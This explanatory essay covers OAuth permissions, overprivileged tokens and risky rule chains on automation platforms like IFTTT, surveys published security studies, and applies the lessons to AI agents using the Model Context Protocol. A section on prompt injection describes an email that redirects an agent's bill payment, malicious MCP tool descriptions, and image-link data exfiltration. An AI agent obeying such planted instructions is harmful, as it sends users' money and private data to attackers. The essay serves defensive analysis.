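# Delegated authority for AI agents: what the security flaws of trigger-action automation platforms teach

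## How does a person hand authority to an automation platform or an AI agent?

An automation platform is an online service that runs standing instructions across a person's other accounts and devices. Well-known examples are IFTTT (short for "If This Then That"), Zapier and Microsoft Power Automate. A user can set one up to copy each photo she posts on Instagram into her Dropbox folder, or to switch off the oven when the smoke alarm sounds, and it will keep doing so for years without her attention. Security researchers usually call these services trigger-action platforms. An AI agent, a more recent kind of software, is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to outside tools to carry out a task the user describes in ordinary words.

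An automation platform or AI agent needs the owner's permission to access a mailbox or bank account, and it can keep that permission long after the owner has closed the browser. Since about 2017, researchers have documented problems with stored permissions on automation platforms. AI agents now get the same sort of access, often through the same protocol, so these findings are a sensible place to start when judging agents.

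Suppose a user links her email, cloud drive and bank account to both an automation platform and an AI agent. On the platform, she creates the rule "when the electricity company emails a bill, save it to my drive". She gives the agent the task "pay the electricity bill that came by email if it is under $150". The bill is for $120. The rule doesn't require the link to her bank account, and the task doesn't require the link to her drive.

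### Rules and connectors

A rule joins a trigger to one or more actions. The trigger is an event at one service, such as the arrival of an email, and an action is something the platform then does at another service, such as uploading a file. The platform reaches each service through a connector, which offers a fixed menu of triggers and actions. IFTTT first called its rules recipes and its connectors channels, and later renamed them applets and services. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) counted 297 connectors and more than 200,000 recipes on IFTTT as of April 2016. The Google Drive connector then offered no triggers and only four actions: upload a file from a web address, create a document, append to a document, and add a row to a spreadsheet. The bill-saving rule would need only the upload action.

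A rule can contain filter code, a short program that can alter the rule's action or skip it. *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms*, by Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues, describes a rule that posts a message to the chat service Slack whenever an email arrives from a particular bank. The email service sends the platform the email's sender, subject, body and time as labelled data, and the platform copies the sender and subject into the Slack message. The rule's filter code skips the message before 9 am and after 5 pm.

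So a rule can make choices, but its author wrote every branch in advance. In the example, an email to the user can determine whether the platform saves a file, but no email can add a bank transfer to the rule.

### How OAuth passes on permission

The crude way to let a platform into an account is to give it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The platform has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can shut out one platform only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one platform exposes everything the password protects.

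OAuth, the protocol Hardt's document defines, replaces the password with a separate credential for each company that wants access. Before any user turns up, the developer of the drive connector registers the platform with the drive's provider, which issues a client ID (a public name) and a client secret. Linking the drive then takes these steps:

1. The user presses "connect" on the platform's website. The platform sends her browser to the drive provider's authorization server, the machine that issues permissions. The request contains the client ID, a return address, and the scope: labels for the kinds of operation the platform wants to perform.
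2. The provider asks her to log in and shows a consent screen that explains the scope. She types her password on the provider's own page, so the platform never receives it.
3. If she agrees, the provider redirects her browser to the return address with an authorization code attached. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The platform's server contacts the provider's server directly, presents the code along with its client ID and secret, and receives an access token in exchange.
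5. From then on the platform attaches the token to every request it makes to the drive. The drive checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, and carries the request out.

The token is a lasting credential, so it travels only between the two servers and not through the user's browser, where other software on her device may be able to read it. The browser carries only a code, which a thief can't exchange for the token without the platform's secret.

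Security depends partly on the scopes that each service defines for its own permissions, since OAuth has no central list. A drive provider might offer separate scopes for adding and deleting files, or a single scope that covers both. The platform cannot request less than the narrowest scope on offer, and it may request more than it needs. Fernandes and colleagues found that most of the IFTTT connectors they tested could perform operations that none of their triggers or actions used.

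The other is time. An access token may expire quickly (after an hour in Hardt's sample response), but the provider can issue a refresh token with it, a second credential that the platform exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. This lets a rule save a bill at three in the morning, and she consents only once, when she links the account. Chen and colleagues point out that platforms request broad tokens partly so that she can build many rules on one account without logging in again for each.

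### Why a lost token is dangerous

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. In practice, the platform puts the word "Bearer" and the token, a string of characters, in the header of its request, and anyone who has copied the token can send the same header.

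A stolen token is still a smaller loss than a stolen password, since its scope limits what the thief can do and the user can revoke it without disturbing her other links. The theft is hard to spot because the thief's requests look just like the platform's, with a valid token and an operation within scope. Automation platforms make the problem worse by gathering tokens in one place. Fernandes and colleagues warn that a break-in at IFTTT would expose tokens belonging to millions of users.

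*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It advises limiting each token to the minimum its application needs, down to particular resources and actions. It also advises services to issue sender-constrained tokens, which work only for senders who can also prove they know a secret. These protect against a thief who finds a token in a log file, but they do much less against someone who controls the platform's servers, because that person can probably use the platform's secret as well.

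### How an agent calls tools

A language model by itself only produces text. If a person asks it to pay a bill, it can list the steps, but the person has to carry them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent can carry out the steps itself by using tools. The surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. To use one, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The program performs the call and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then writes another request or an answer to the user.

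For the electricity bill, the model might first call an email tool to search for messages from the company, then call it again to open the newest one. It reads that the bill is $120, checks that this is within the user's $150 limit, and calls the bank's payment tool with an amount and an account number. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the email contained only a link to the bill, the model might open a web page first.

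Developers once had to build a separate connection between each AI application and each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these connections a common format. An MCP server works roughly like a connector, offering tools for one service, such as a mailbox. An MCP client inside the AI application gets the list of tools from the server and passes on the model's calls. The format is simple enough that a sample call in the July 2026 release announcement contains little more than the tool name "search" and the query "otters". By then, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

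The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for permissions, but authorization is optional in its November 2025 specification, and a server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from local settings instead (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located 7,973 live servers on the open internet and found that about 41% let anyone use their tools without credentials, 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on fixed keys. The 41% is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

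When MCP uses OAuth, the AI application takes the role the automation platform had in the steps above, and the MCP server takes the role of the drive. The server that issues the tokens may belong to a third party, as the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains in its guide to these roles.

An application on the user's laptop cannot keep a client secret, since anyone with a copy of the program could extract it. The application instead generates a new secret for each linking attempt, sends only a scrambled version with the first request, and reveals the original when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts only the code cannot exchange it without the original secret.

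Delegation can also involve more than one step. Of the 119 OAuth-using servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 passed requests on to another service. If a bank's tools came from such an intermediary, the agent would use one token to reach the intermediary, which would use another to reach the bank. The specification forbids the intermediary to pass the first token to the bank.

On an automation platform, the user chooses the operations in advance by setting a rule that fixes the trigger, the action and the fields, whereas an AI agent chooses its steps at run time in response to what it finds. The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason, and it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Because this is only a recommendation, an application can leave out the confirmation step.

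### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent is useful because it chooses its steps in response to what it reads, but this also lets other people influence what it does. The model receives the user's task, the tool descriptions and the contents of her emails as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the source of each part and train the model to put the user's wishes first, but nothing guarantees that it won't act on a sentence in an email. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the agent will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

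Suppose a stranger sends the user a message titled "Your electricity bill" and writes in it that assistants handling the payment should use a new account number. If the model follows this instruction, it sends $120 to the stranger. The user's $150 limit does not block the payment, because it restricts only the amount.

The stranger in this story has no access to the bank, but has got the agent to use its access. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The request looks valid to the bank because the token is genuine, the bank issued it to this agent, and its scope includes payments. OAuth establishes which program may act on the account, but not whose wishes lie behind a particular request.

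Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) applies the term more narrowly, to intermediary servers where an attacker with a stolen authorization code can obtain a token for another service without the user's consent. An intermediary that uses a single fixed client ID with that service must therefore get the user's consent separately for each newly registered client. This attack doesn't require a language model to misread anything. Both problems arise because a trusted go-between acts for the wrong party, but a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

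### Three attackers

How much harm is possible depends on what an attacker controls at the outset, and studies of these systems start from quite different assumptions.

The most powerful attacker has taken over the platform or the agent itself, along with the stored tokens. Fernandes and colleagues design for this case, as do Chen and colleagues, who assume from the start that the platform is untrustworthy and may rewrite users' rules to collect more of their data. Without waiting for an electricity bill, this attacker can use the tokens to read mail, delete files or move money as far as each scope allows, including through the bank link that the user's rule never needed. A successful prompt injection gives an attacker less power, because it steers some of the agent's calls but does not by itself provide a copy of the tokens.

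Another attacker offers a malicious connector or rule and waits for people to install it. *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, explains why open marketplaces make this easy. In ordinary OAuth, a well-known company such as Google runs the authorization server, and little-known applications ask it for access. On an automation platform, the well-known company is the one asking for access, and any outside developer can supply both a connector and the authorization server behind it. The platform may review the connector before listing it, but the developer still controls the server and can keep it harmless until the review is over. Some platforms also let developers share connectors by private link, without review. Luo and colleagues used a malicious connector to capture a victim's links to other, honest services. The equivalent for agents is a malicious MCP server, which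 gives the attacker an extra way in because the model reads the tool descriptions that the server's author wrote.

The last attacker is an outsider who has no token and has not had the user install anything, but who controls something that gets read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. An outsider who can pass off an email as the electricity company's can get the bill-saving rule to put an unwanted file in the user's drive, which is a nuisance and perhaps a way to deliver malware. The same email might lead the agent to change who gets paid, search the rest of the mailbox, or call a tool the user had forgotten she linked.

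## How much unneeded access did automation platforms hold?

The harm a thief could do with an automation platform's tokens depends partly on how much access they give beyond what users' rules need. Security researchers call this excess access overprivilege. Fernandes and colleagues measured it on IFTTT. Their figures describe the platform in 2016 and 2017, not today.

### Two kinds of overprivilege

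The bill-saving rule uses only one of the Google Drive connector's four actions, but IFTTT gets permission for all four when the user links her drive, because she authorizes the connector, not each rule. This can be called rule-level overprivilege, meaning that the connector can do more than the user's rules need. The link to her bank is an extreme case because no rule uses it.

A token can also permit operations that the connector doesn't offer, which is called token-level overprivilege. For example, the token IFTTT held for Google Drive could delete files, although the connector had no trigger or action for deleting them. No rule a user writes can use this extra access, so it helps only someone who obtains the token and sends requests directly to Google Drive.

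Rule-level overprivilege followed almost automatically from how IFTTT worked. Its 297 connectors offered an average of 3.5 triggers and 2 actions each (the medians were 2 and 1), while a rule used only one trigger and one action. Fernandes and colleagues counted what the connectors offered, not which rules people had switched on, so they have no figure for how many users were affected. A user whose rules covered every trigger and action of her connectors would have had no rule-level overprivilege. Token-level overprivilege doesn't depend on anyone's rules, so it could be tested from outside.

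### What users saw when they linked an account

The researchers opened test accounts and tried to link all 297 connectors. They recorded the consent screen and permission request for 128. Of the rest, 40 needed no authorization, 67 required a device or a paid subscription, 33 worked only through a phone app, and 29 were defunct or broken.

At 122 of the 128 services, users could only accept or refuse the whole request, even though 106 of those connectors had several triggers or actions. Evernote and LinkedIn let users choose how long the permission would last. Only four services (AT&T M2X, Facebook, Pushover and SmartThings) let them choose which data or devices to share.

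The explanations on the screens were better than the choices, but not as good as the paper's headline count suggests. According to its introduction, 101 of the 128 services gave a good or acceptable explanation of what the user was sharing. In the detailed results, only 76 of these, or about 59% of all the services, count as adequate, and the other 25 are described as vague or insufficient. The remaining 27 services explained nothing.

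Of the 128 requests, 107 had opaque scopes or none at all. The label was "ifttt" in 77, 26 contained no scope, and four used a generic word such as "app". The other 21 used labels with some meaning, such as Pinterest's "read_public" and "write_public". An opaque label does not prove overprivilege, since a service could define "ifttt" to cover only what the connector does. Someone had to try the tokens to find out what access they gave.

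### How to test a closed system

IFTTT and most of the services it connected to kept their code private. OAuth doesn't require a service to publish which operations a scope permits. IFTTT's own tokens passed directly between servers, where an outsider couldn't read them.

Fernandes and colleagues got round this by obtaining tokens with the same privileges. For 18 of the 24 connectors they tested, they registered their own application with the service and requested the same scopes as IFTTT. For five others, they exploited weak OAuth set-ups. These services would still send a token through the user's browser without asking for the client secret, so the researchers could capture one by attacking their own test accounts. For the last connector, for the electronics maker Particle, they used an actual IFTTT token.

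They then listed each service's documented functions, which are operations that outside programs can request, such as deleting a file. Their software called every function twice, once with the valid token and once with a deliberately corrupted copy. Most calls failed even with the valid token because the software filled in random inputs, but comparing the two error messages could still show whether that token had permission. For example, a request to delete a file that doesn't exist might return "not authorized" with the corrupted token and "file not found" with the valid one, which means the valid token has permission to delete files.

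Finally, the researchers went through the functions by hand and counted as needed any that could plausibly serve one of the connector's triggers or actions. Where they couldn't tell whether a token had access to a function, they didn't count it as surplus. The result is therefore a lower bound on token-level overprivilege in the connectors they tested.

The researchers could test only services with public documentation for their functions, which left 69 of the 128. From these they chose all 16 that involved physical devices and eight of the most popular others.

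### What the tokens could do

Of the 24 connectors, 18 had access to functions they did not need. These were all eight connectors for ordinary online services and ten of the 16 for devices. Of the 941 functions tested, the connectors had unneeded access to 625 and no unneeded access to 142. Access to the other 174 remained unclear. The paper reports an average of 26 unneeded functions per overprivileged connector, but this seems to be a mistake, because 26 is the average over all 24 connectors. The average over the 18 overprivileged ones is about 35.

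| Connector | Functions tested | Accessible but unneeded | Example of an unneeded function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 217 | 172 | Start a refund |
| Twitter | 92 | 72 | Delete a tweet |
| Dropbox | 81 | 61 | Create a link that shares a file |
| MyFox Home Control | 72 | 61 | Stop a camera recording |
| Google Drive | 34 | 31 | Delete a file |
| Particle | 34 | 15 | Replace a device's firmware |

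Particle sells small, internet-connected programmable chips that hobbyists build into their own devices. The IFTTT connector could monitor a chip, publish an event or call a function that the owner had already written. Its consent screen also mentioned permission to reprogram the device, though no trigger or action did so. The researchers confirmed that the connector had this permission by installing new firmware on a chip with a single request. An attacker with the token could do the same and make the chip run any code they wrote.

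For Google Drive, users had to grant permission to "View and manage the files in your Google Drive". According to Google's documentation, managing files includes deleting them, and a test with an equivalent token confirmed this. A careful reader could have guessed as much, but could not have removed the permission and kept the upload action.

The six connectors with no surplus access are weak evidence of good practice. They offered only 12 functions between them, and four offered just one, so there was little room for surplus access.

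The finding that three quarters of connectors were overprivileged also applies only to the 24 tested, although the paper's abstract presents it roughly as a finding about all IFTTT connectors. The 24 were not a random sample of the 297, so the untested connectors could have been better or worse. The tested connectors appeared in 46,354 recipes, which is 80.4% of the recipes that used any of the 69 testable connectors but only about 21% of the 219,284 recipes in the whole dataset.

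*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2018), the conference version of the study by Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, is more cautious. It omits the counts for the 128 services and the finding that 18 of 24 connectors were overprivileged. They write that they do not aim to be exhaustive, and they describe only Google Drive, Particle and the home-security system MyFox, all of which were overprivileged. Their slides for the conference talk still include the 107 opaque scopes and the 18 overprivileged connectors, so they had not withdrawn the earlier numbers.

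### Who was responsible?

The services are partly to blame. MyFox offered no scopes, so a connector that armed and disarmed the alarm also had to have permission to stop video recording and turn on the heaters. Particle also seems responsible for the reprogramming problem. Services defined the "ifttt" label specifically for this platform, so Particle could have limited it to what the connector did.

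Finer scopes were not enough by themselves to prevent unneeded access. Facebook had relatively detailed scopes and let users change the request, but its connector still had the largest surplus of access in the study. Fernandes and colleagues do not clearly blame either IFTTT or the services, because either could have written a given connector.

The platforms were more clearly responsible for rule-level overprivilege, because they asked for consent only once per connector. However, a consent screen for every new rule would have annoyed people and probably taught them to click "yes" without reading. The researchers proposed rule-specific tokens to try to narrow permissions without the extra screens. The 2018 version suggests that platforms might also request more access than they currently use to cover future features.

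In *IFTTT security*, an undated thread on the community forum of the British bank Monzo, a reply that appears to come from the bank says that customers approve a broad range of permissions, although the connector supports only transactions and movements between savings pots. The reply says IFTTT cannot use the other permissions but might in the future. Particle's connector also lacked a reprogramming action, yet its token could reprogram a chip. Unless Monzo limited the token itself, a thief who obtained it could have used the other permissions even though the connector offered no actions for them.

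### Does unused access harm anyone?

One can object that overprivilege is harmless until somebody breaks into the platform, because nobody uses the extra access before then. Fernandes and colleagues tested their own accounts and reported no victims. According to the 2018 version, IFTTT also left file deletion out of its menus because it considered the operation too risky. On this view, it might make more sense to spend money on keeping intruders out than on redesigning permissions.

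Attackers can also steal tokens without breaking into the platform. The 2017 study found four connectors where an attacker could send a user to the service's real login page with a changed return address, and receive her token when she logged in. Another 22 were open to a harder version of the attack, which needed malicious software in the user's browser or an unencrypted connection. These attacks steal one user's token at a time, but each theft does more harm when the token grants broad access.

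A large break-in occurred in June 2026 at Klue, a market-intelligence company whose Battlecards product uses clients' sales records from Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer information. Klue is not an automation platform, but like one, it stored OAuth tokens for many clients. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on June 11 an attacker used a compromised credential for the code-hosting service GitHub to insert code into Klue's integration service that collected clients' Salesforce access and refresh tokens. Klue's investigators could not establish how the attacker had obtained the credential.

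The attacker then used the tokens to copy data from the clients' Salesforce accounts. *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) describes automated copying over roughly 24 hours, with nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes in at least one case. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organizations confirmed they were affected, including the password manager LastPass. The stolen data included business contacts and support cases, and the thieves sent extortion emails to the victims. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) attributed the problem to Klue's app connection, not to a flaw in Salesforce's platform.

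McCabe and Feminella write that the data the attacker could reach depended entirely on how the integration's permissions were scoped. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) describes spikes of failed requests, some of which failed because the account had no permission to read the table. Limited permissions therefore protected some data, though they would not have kept the attacker out of Klue.

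It's harder to say how much of the loss came from overprivilege. A product about competitors and lost deals doesn't obviously need support cases, but it may have used them, and neither Klue nor the outside analysts compare what the tokens could reach with what the product required. Even so, the case is a fairly good answer to the objection. Salesforce warned Klue the day after the theft began. Klue responded quickly, shutting down the affected systems that morning, but the attacker had already copied a large amount of data. A company has to narrow its permissions before a breach, because once one starts, there may be only hours left in which narrowing them would help.

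### What has changed since

*Don't Bite Off More than You Can Chew* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined IFTTT again with a different method, using GPT-4 to extract the permissions requested on each consent screen and compare them with the connector's published description. It found excessive requests at 179 of more than 700 services. The excess covered sensitive operations, such as changing or deleting data, in 62 cases and private content in 131. The study excluded 239 services that needed no OAuth consent and 34 that were not in English, so the share with excessive requests among those it could compare was probably about 40%.

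That does not mean things had improved from the 75% of 2017. Wan and colleagues compared descriptions and did not test tokens, so they would miss any access that a consent screen failed to mention. They also covered far more services, whereas the earlier study had picked popular ones and physical devices. The two studies are easier to compare on user choice, where there is little sign of progress. Wan and colleagues found only four services that let users tick individual permissions. Some consent pages let users limit access in another way. Honeywell's undated *IFTTT Permissions* page, for example, lets users select which thermostats IFTTT may control.

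IFTTT now tells users that its stored tokens give it "limited access" to their accounts, and that it uses this access only when necessary to run the applets and connections they have enabled. IFTTT's promise to use the access only when necessary would not restrain someone who stole the tokens. Users still connect a whole service at a time, as they did in 2016. They can remove a service and its token in their account settings, but they have to remember that the connection exists.

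According to Zapier's guidance for developers, last changed in April 2026, users must reconnect their accounts before they can use a new action that needs an additional scope. This makes it tempting for developers to request broad scopes at the start, which can spare users the trouble. A developer can remove a scope once no action needs it, but accounts that are already connected can keep the old permission until their owners reconnect, and owners whose rules still work have no particular reason to.

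## What went wrong when rules and services were chained together?

A token's excess access matters mostly when someone steals the token. But a rule with only the access it needs can also do harm while working exactly as its owner set it up, because it connects two previously separate services. A stranger's email can trigger an action in someone's account, and a private event can end up on a public page.

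### Labelling a single rule

Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, searched for such rules among those that IFTTT users had shared publicly by May 2016. Merging rules with the same trigger and action left 19,323. They labeled every trigger and action for secrecy (who could know that the event had happened) and integrity (who could cause it).

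There are four secrecy labels. "Private" means only the user knows, as with a text message she receives. "Restricted physical" includes people nearby, who might see a light come on, and "restricted online" includes a limited group such as her Facebook friends. "Public" means anyone can know. A rule violates secrecy if its trigger is more private than its action. It also violates secrecy if it passes information between the two restricted groups, because the people in her house and her Facebook friends are different people.

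The integrity labels run from "trusted", for events only the user should be able to cause, to "untrusted", for events anyone can cause, with the same two restricted groups in between. "Trusted other" covers sources that outsiders could hardly manipulate, such as an official weather report, and "untrusted group" covers events that take a crowd to cause, such as voting a post to the top of a forum. A rule has an integrity violation if a less trusted trigger controls a more trusted action, or if its trigger and action belong to different restricted groups.

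One rule in the study publicly posts each new photo from a phone's front camera to the photo-sharing site Flickr. This is a secrecy violation because a private trigger, a new photo that only the user can see, leads to a public action that shows the photo to anyone. She may want this for her holiday pictures, but the rule will also publish a photo of her passport.

The rule that saves electricity bills to a cloud drive has an integrity violation because its trigger is less trusted than its action. The trigger is untrusted because an outsider can imitate the company's emails. The action is trusted if only the user should be able to add files to the folder, or restricted online if people she shares it with should be able to as well. Surbatovich and colleagues discuss a similar rule that saves all email attachments to OneDrive. It would copy a malicious attachment to every device she syncs, where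 she might open it without seeing the suspicious email it came from.

The bill rule might also violate secrecy, depending on whether she shares the folder. The researchers couldn't see settings like this, so they gave such an action both labels. If only some combinations of labels broke the order, they counted the rule as a possible violation.

They flagged 9,637 rules, or 49.9%. Of all the rules, 22.9% had only integrity violations, 16.7% had only secrecy violations and 10.3% had both. The total drops to 37.0% without the violations that were only possible. Widely adopted rules were no safer than the others.

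A flagged rule isn't necessarily dangerous. The most common integrity violation went from "trusted other" to "trusted", as when a new article on the *New York Times* website changes the lighting in a room. The next most common, from "untrusted" to "trusted", is more worrying. One such rule changes the user's phone wallpaper whenever someone posts an image in a section of Reddit, so anyone with a Reddit account can choose the picture. Most secrecy violations exposed private information to a limited group, and only 16% made information public.

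The researchers also judged what harm each of 200 randomly sampled flagged rules could do, using the first 20 for practice. A little over a third seemed harmless, such as one that adds a line to a text file whenever a smart switch turns off. Most of the others could embarrass the user or reveal her habits. About 13% threatened her devices or online accounts, and about 10% raised the risk of physical harm, for example by turning off the lights when the last person leaves, which shows burglars that the house is empty. The researchers based these judgements on the rules' descriptions and did not ask the people who used them.

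### Malicious code inside a shared rule

The labels describe a rule's trigger and action, on the assumption that the platform only carries data from one to the other. But many rules also contain filter code, and someone who installed another person's rule on IFTTT could not read that code or even tell whether there was any. The rule's author could change the code later without telling anyone. Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld showed in *If This Then What?* (2018) how an author could use filter code to steal data.

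IFTTT had tried to make filter code safe by preventing it from sending anything over the internet itself and letting it affect only the rule's own action. However, the details of that action often include web addresses, which can carry data.

The slides for the talk by Bastys and colleagues use a rule that emails the user a map whenever she parks her BMW. The attack works like this:

1. The filter code adds an image to the email, too small for her to see. The image's web address leads to the attacker's server, and the code attaches the parking location to the end of it.
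2. When she opens the email, her email program requests the image from that address.
3. The attacker's server receives the request and records the full address, including the location.

She still gets her map, so she has no reason to suspect anything. (AI assistants have since proved open to the same trick.)

Another version of the attack doesn't need the user to open an email. When a rule backs up new phone photos to Google Drive, IFTTT puts each photo at its own web address and tells Google Drive to fetch it from there. Malicious filter code can replace that address with the address of the attacker's server, with the photo's real address attached. The server fetches the photo, keeps a copy and passes it on to Google Drive, so the backup arrives as usual. If the user keeps her Drive folder private, the secrecy labels wouldn't flag this rule, because the rule as written moves the photo from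 one private place to another.

To estimate how many rules could leak data in this way, the researchers classified by hand the triggers and actions in a collection of 279,828 IFTTT rules from May 2017. They judged that 394 of 1,426 triggers carried private information and that 159 of 891 actions could send data out through a link or an image. About 30% of the rules combined such a trigger with such an action, and some 8 million users had installed them. Of these rules, 99% were written by someone other than IFTTT or the companies whose services they used.

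The 30% figure covers rules whose authors *could* steal private data. The researchers couldn't check whether any did, because the filter code was hidden from them too. They tried the attacks only with private rules on their own accounts, and they don't report finding a malicious rule in use.

Filter code can also cause harm by skipping an action. One rule, with 5,100 installations, texted a chosen contact whenever the user called 911 from an Android phone. A single line of filter code could have blocked the text.

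The invisible-image attack also worked in tests on Zapier and Microsoft Flow (now Power Automate). Zapier reviewed rules before publishing them, and the researchers did not test whether a malicious one would get through. According to Bastys and colleagues, all the platforms acknowledged the problems, and IFTTT planned to limit filter code to premium users. That would reduce the number of possible attackers but wouldn't stop filter code from leaking data. The researchers proposed, among other defenses, tracking private data through the filter code.

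### When one rule sets off another

People who automate their homes often have dozens of rules, and one rule's action can trigger another. In explicit chaining, the rules are linked through a single service. For instance, a rule that emails the user can set off another that reacts to new email. In implicit chaining, the link is something physical that both rules involve, such as temperature, light or sound.

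*Securing IoT Apps* (Balliu, Bastys and Sabelfeld, 2019) describes a user with one rule that turns on the heating when she leaves work and another that opens the windows when the room gets too warm. Both are sensible, but together they may open the windows of an empty house. In another example, one rule opens a water valve to feed the sprinklers when there is smoke, and another shuts the valve when a sensor detects a leak, so the second rule could cut off the water during a fire.

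A chain can also extend an outsider's influence further than any single rule would. Surbatovich and colleagues describe a rule that saves any Facebook photo a user is tagged in to an album on her phone, and another that posts everything new in that album to her public Flickr page. Together, the rules let anyone who can tag her publish a picture on her Flickr page. When the researchers assembled artificial sets of 30 or 40 rules, each set contained between one and two chains on average, nearly all only two rules long. Sets of 20 rules averaged 0.3 chains.

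*Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool called iRuler that searches a set of rules for harmful interactions. It distinguishes six classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | Another rule performs the same action without the safety condition | One rule opens the window above 30°C only if the user is home in the daytime, and another opens it above 30°C regardless |
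| Condition block | A rule never runs because its condition is never met | The user wants an alert if there is motion at the door while the alarm is armed, but another rule disarms the alarm on motion |
| Action revert | One rule undoes what another has just done | Motion turns a light on, and another rule turns off any light that comes on |
| Action conflict | Rules issue opposite commands in an unpredictable order | One rule unlocks the door on motion, another locks it at 11 pm, and somebody walks past at 11 pm |
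| Action loop | An action leads back to itself | IFTTT phones the user about each new appointment, and each missed call creates an appointment |
| Action duplicate | The same action happens more than once | Two rules both make the same payment |

To find these, iRuler uses model checking, a technique that explores the states a system can get into and looks for any that break a requirement. It first builds a model of the home that tracks the state of each device, such as "heater on", and conditions such as the bedroom temperature. The model includes the physical effects of devices, so a running heater raises the temperature by a fixed amount in each unit of time. Each rule becomes a possible step from one state to another.

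For the heating and window rules, the search might begin with the heating off, the windows shut and the user at work. She leaves work, and the heating comes on. In the model, the temperature eventually crosses the threshold, and the windows open while nobody is home. iRuler can detect this even if it matches none of the six classes, because it can also check the user's own requirements, such as "the windows never open while I am out".

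iRuler repeats the search from every combination of device states. Because this could run indefinitely, its model leaves out times and temperatures that no rule mentions, and the search stops after a set number of steps (15 in the paper's example). iRuler can therefore miss problems that appear only after more steps.

Finding these chains also requires knowing which actions can set off which triggers, and IFTTT doesn't publish this. Simply assuming that any action at a service can set off any trigger there produced 6,637 links. Many were false, such as a link from locking a door to a rise in humidity, made only because one company's system handles both. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a program to infer the links from the written descriptions of triggers and actions. It removed 72% of the false links and missed about 9% of the real ones. The researchers judged which links were real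 by reading the descriptions themselves, since they couldn't buy and test hundreds of devices.

The researchers then collected 315,393 IFTTT rules in October 2018. About 65% had an action that could directly set off another rule, and about 20% had a trigger that another rule could directly set off. Each user's active rules were private, so the researchers made up plausible sets of 2 to 60 rules. When they favoured popular rules, 66% of the sets had at least one harmful interaction.

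Duplicate actions were by far the most common problem, partly because different authors had published rules that did the same thing. Many duplicates are only a nuisance, so the results don't show that two thirds of IFTTT users had a dangerous home. The researchers also assumed that any action that might set off a trigger always did so. In a separate test, they treated all the rules published by one author as a set. Leaving out duplicates, about one in five authors would have a problem with at least ten rules switched on. However, none of these figures include the two classes that involve conditions, because conditions are part of the hidden filter code.

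Some of the combinations they found would be hard to spot by reading the rules one at a time. One rule armed a home alarm at 10 am and kept it armed until the user's phone joined the home Wi-Fi. Another switched off the Wi-Fi at 9:55. With both running, the alarm would come on even if the user was at home. Both rules were real, but the study doesn't show that anyone used them together.

Later research has added more classes. *TAPFixer* (2024), which also repairs faulty rules automatically, lists eight patterns of interference, including cases where a delayed action overrides or interrupts another rule's action.

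### Checking the rules people really used

All these counts relied on published rules, so the researchers had to guess how people used them. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected the rules of 28 people, with their permission, in April and May 2018 and asked them about the rules. The participants had 732 rules, or 743 after the researchers split up those with several actions.

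The researchers first relabelled all the triggers and actions, because IFTTT had added so many that the 2017 labels covered only 158 of the rules. They also added two labels for small trusted groups such as a household. Using the new labels, they flagged 423 rules (56.9%), slightly more than in the earlier study. Of these, 269 had possible secrecy violations and 319 had possible integrity violations, and many had both.

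The researchers then rechecked the flagged rules, using the titles people had given them and the survey answers. Only about 10% of the rules flagged for secrecy, or just over 3% of all the rules, could lead to significant secrecy harm. Just under 20% of those flagged for integrity posed serious risks. The paper gives this as 8.6% of all the rules, although the 61 rules it describes would be 8.2%. In 40 of the 61, the action started an automation on another service, and the researchers generally couldn't tell what that automation did. They advised caution with these rules but hadn't shown that the rules were harmful.

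Most flags were harmless. The labels had to allow for the possibility that cloud folders were shared, but when Cobb and colleagues asked about 41 rules that used Google Drive, Google Sheets or Dropbox, the owners said they shared none of those files or folders. Many rules that seemed to send messages to other people actually sent them to the user. And 64% of the rules flagged for integrity only kept a log or notified the user, often about something that other people were supposed to cause, as in "Text me if the CDC (the US public health agency) reports a zombie outbreak".

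The researchers may have been too lenient with this last group, which included rules that save files to Dropbox. The 2017 study treated rules that save email attachments to a cloud drive as a way to spread malware. Participants said malware would make them very upset for 32 of the 46 rules where the survey raised that risk, a higher share than for any other harm in the survey.

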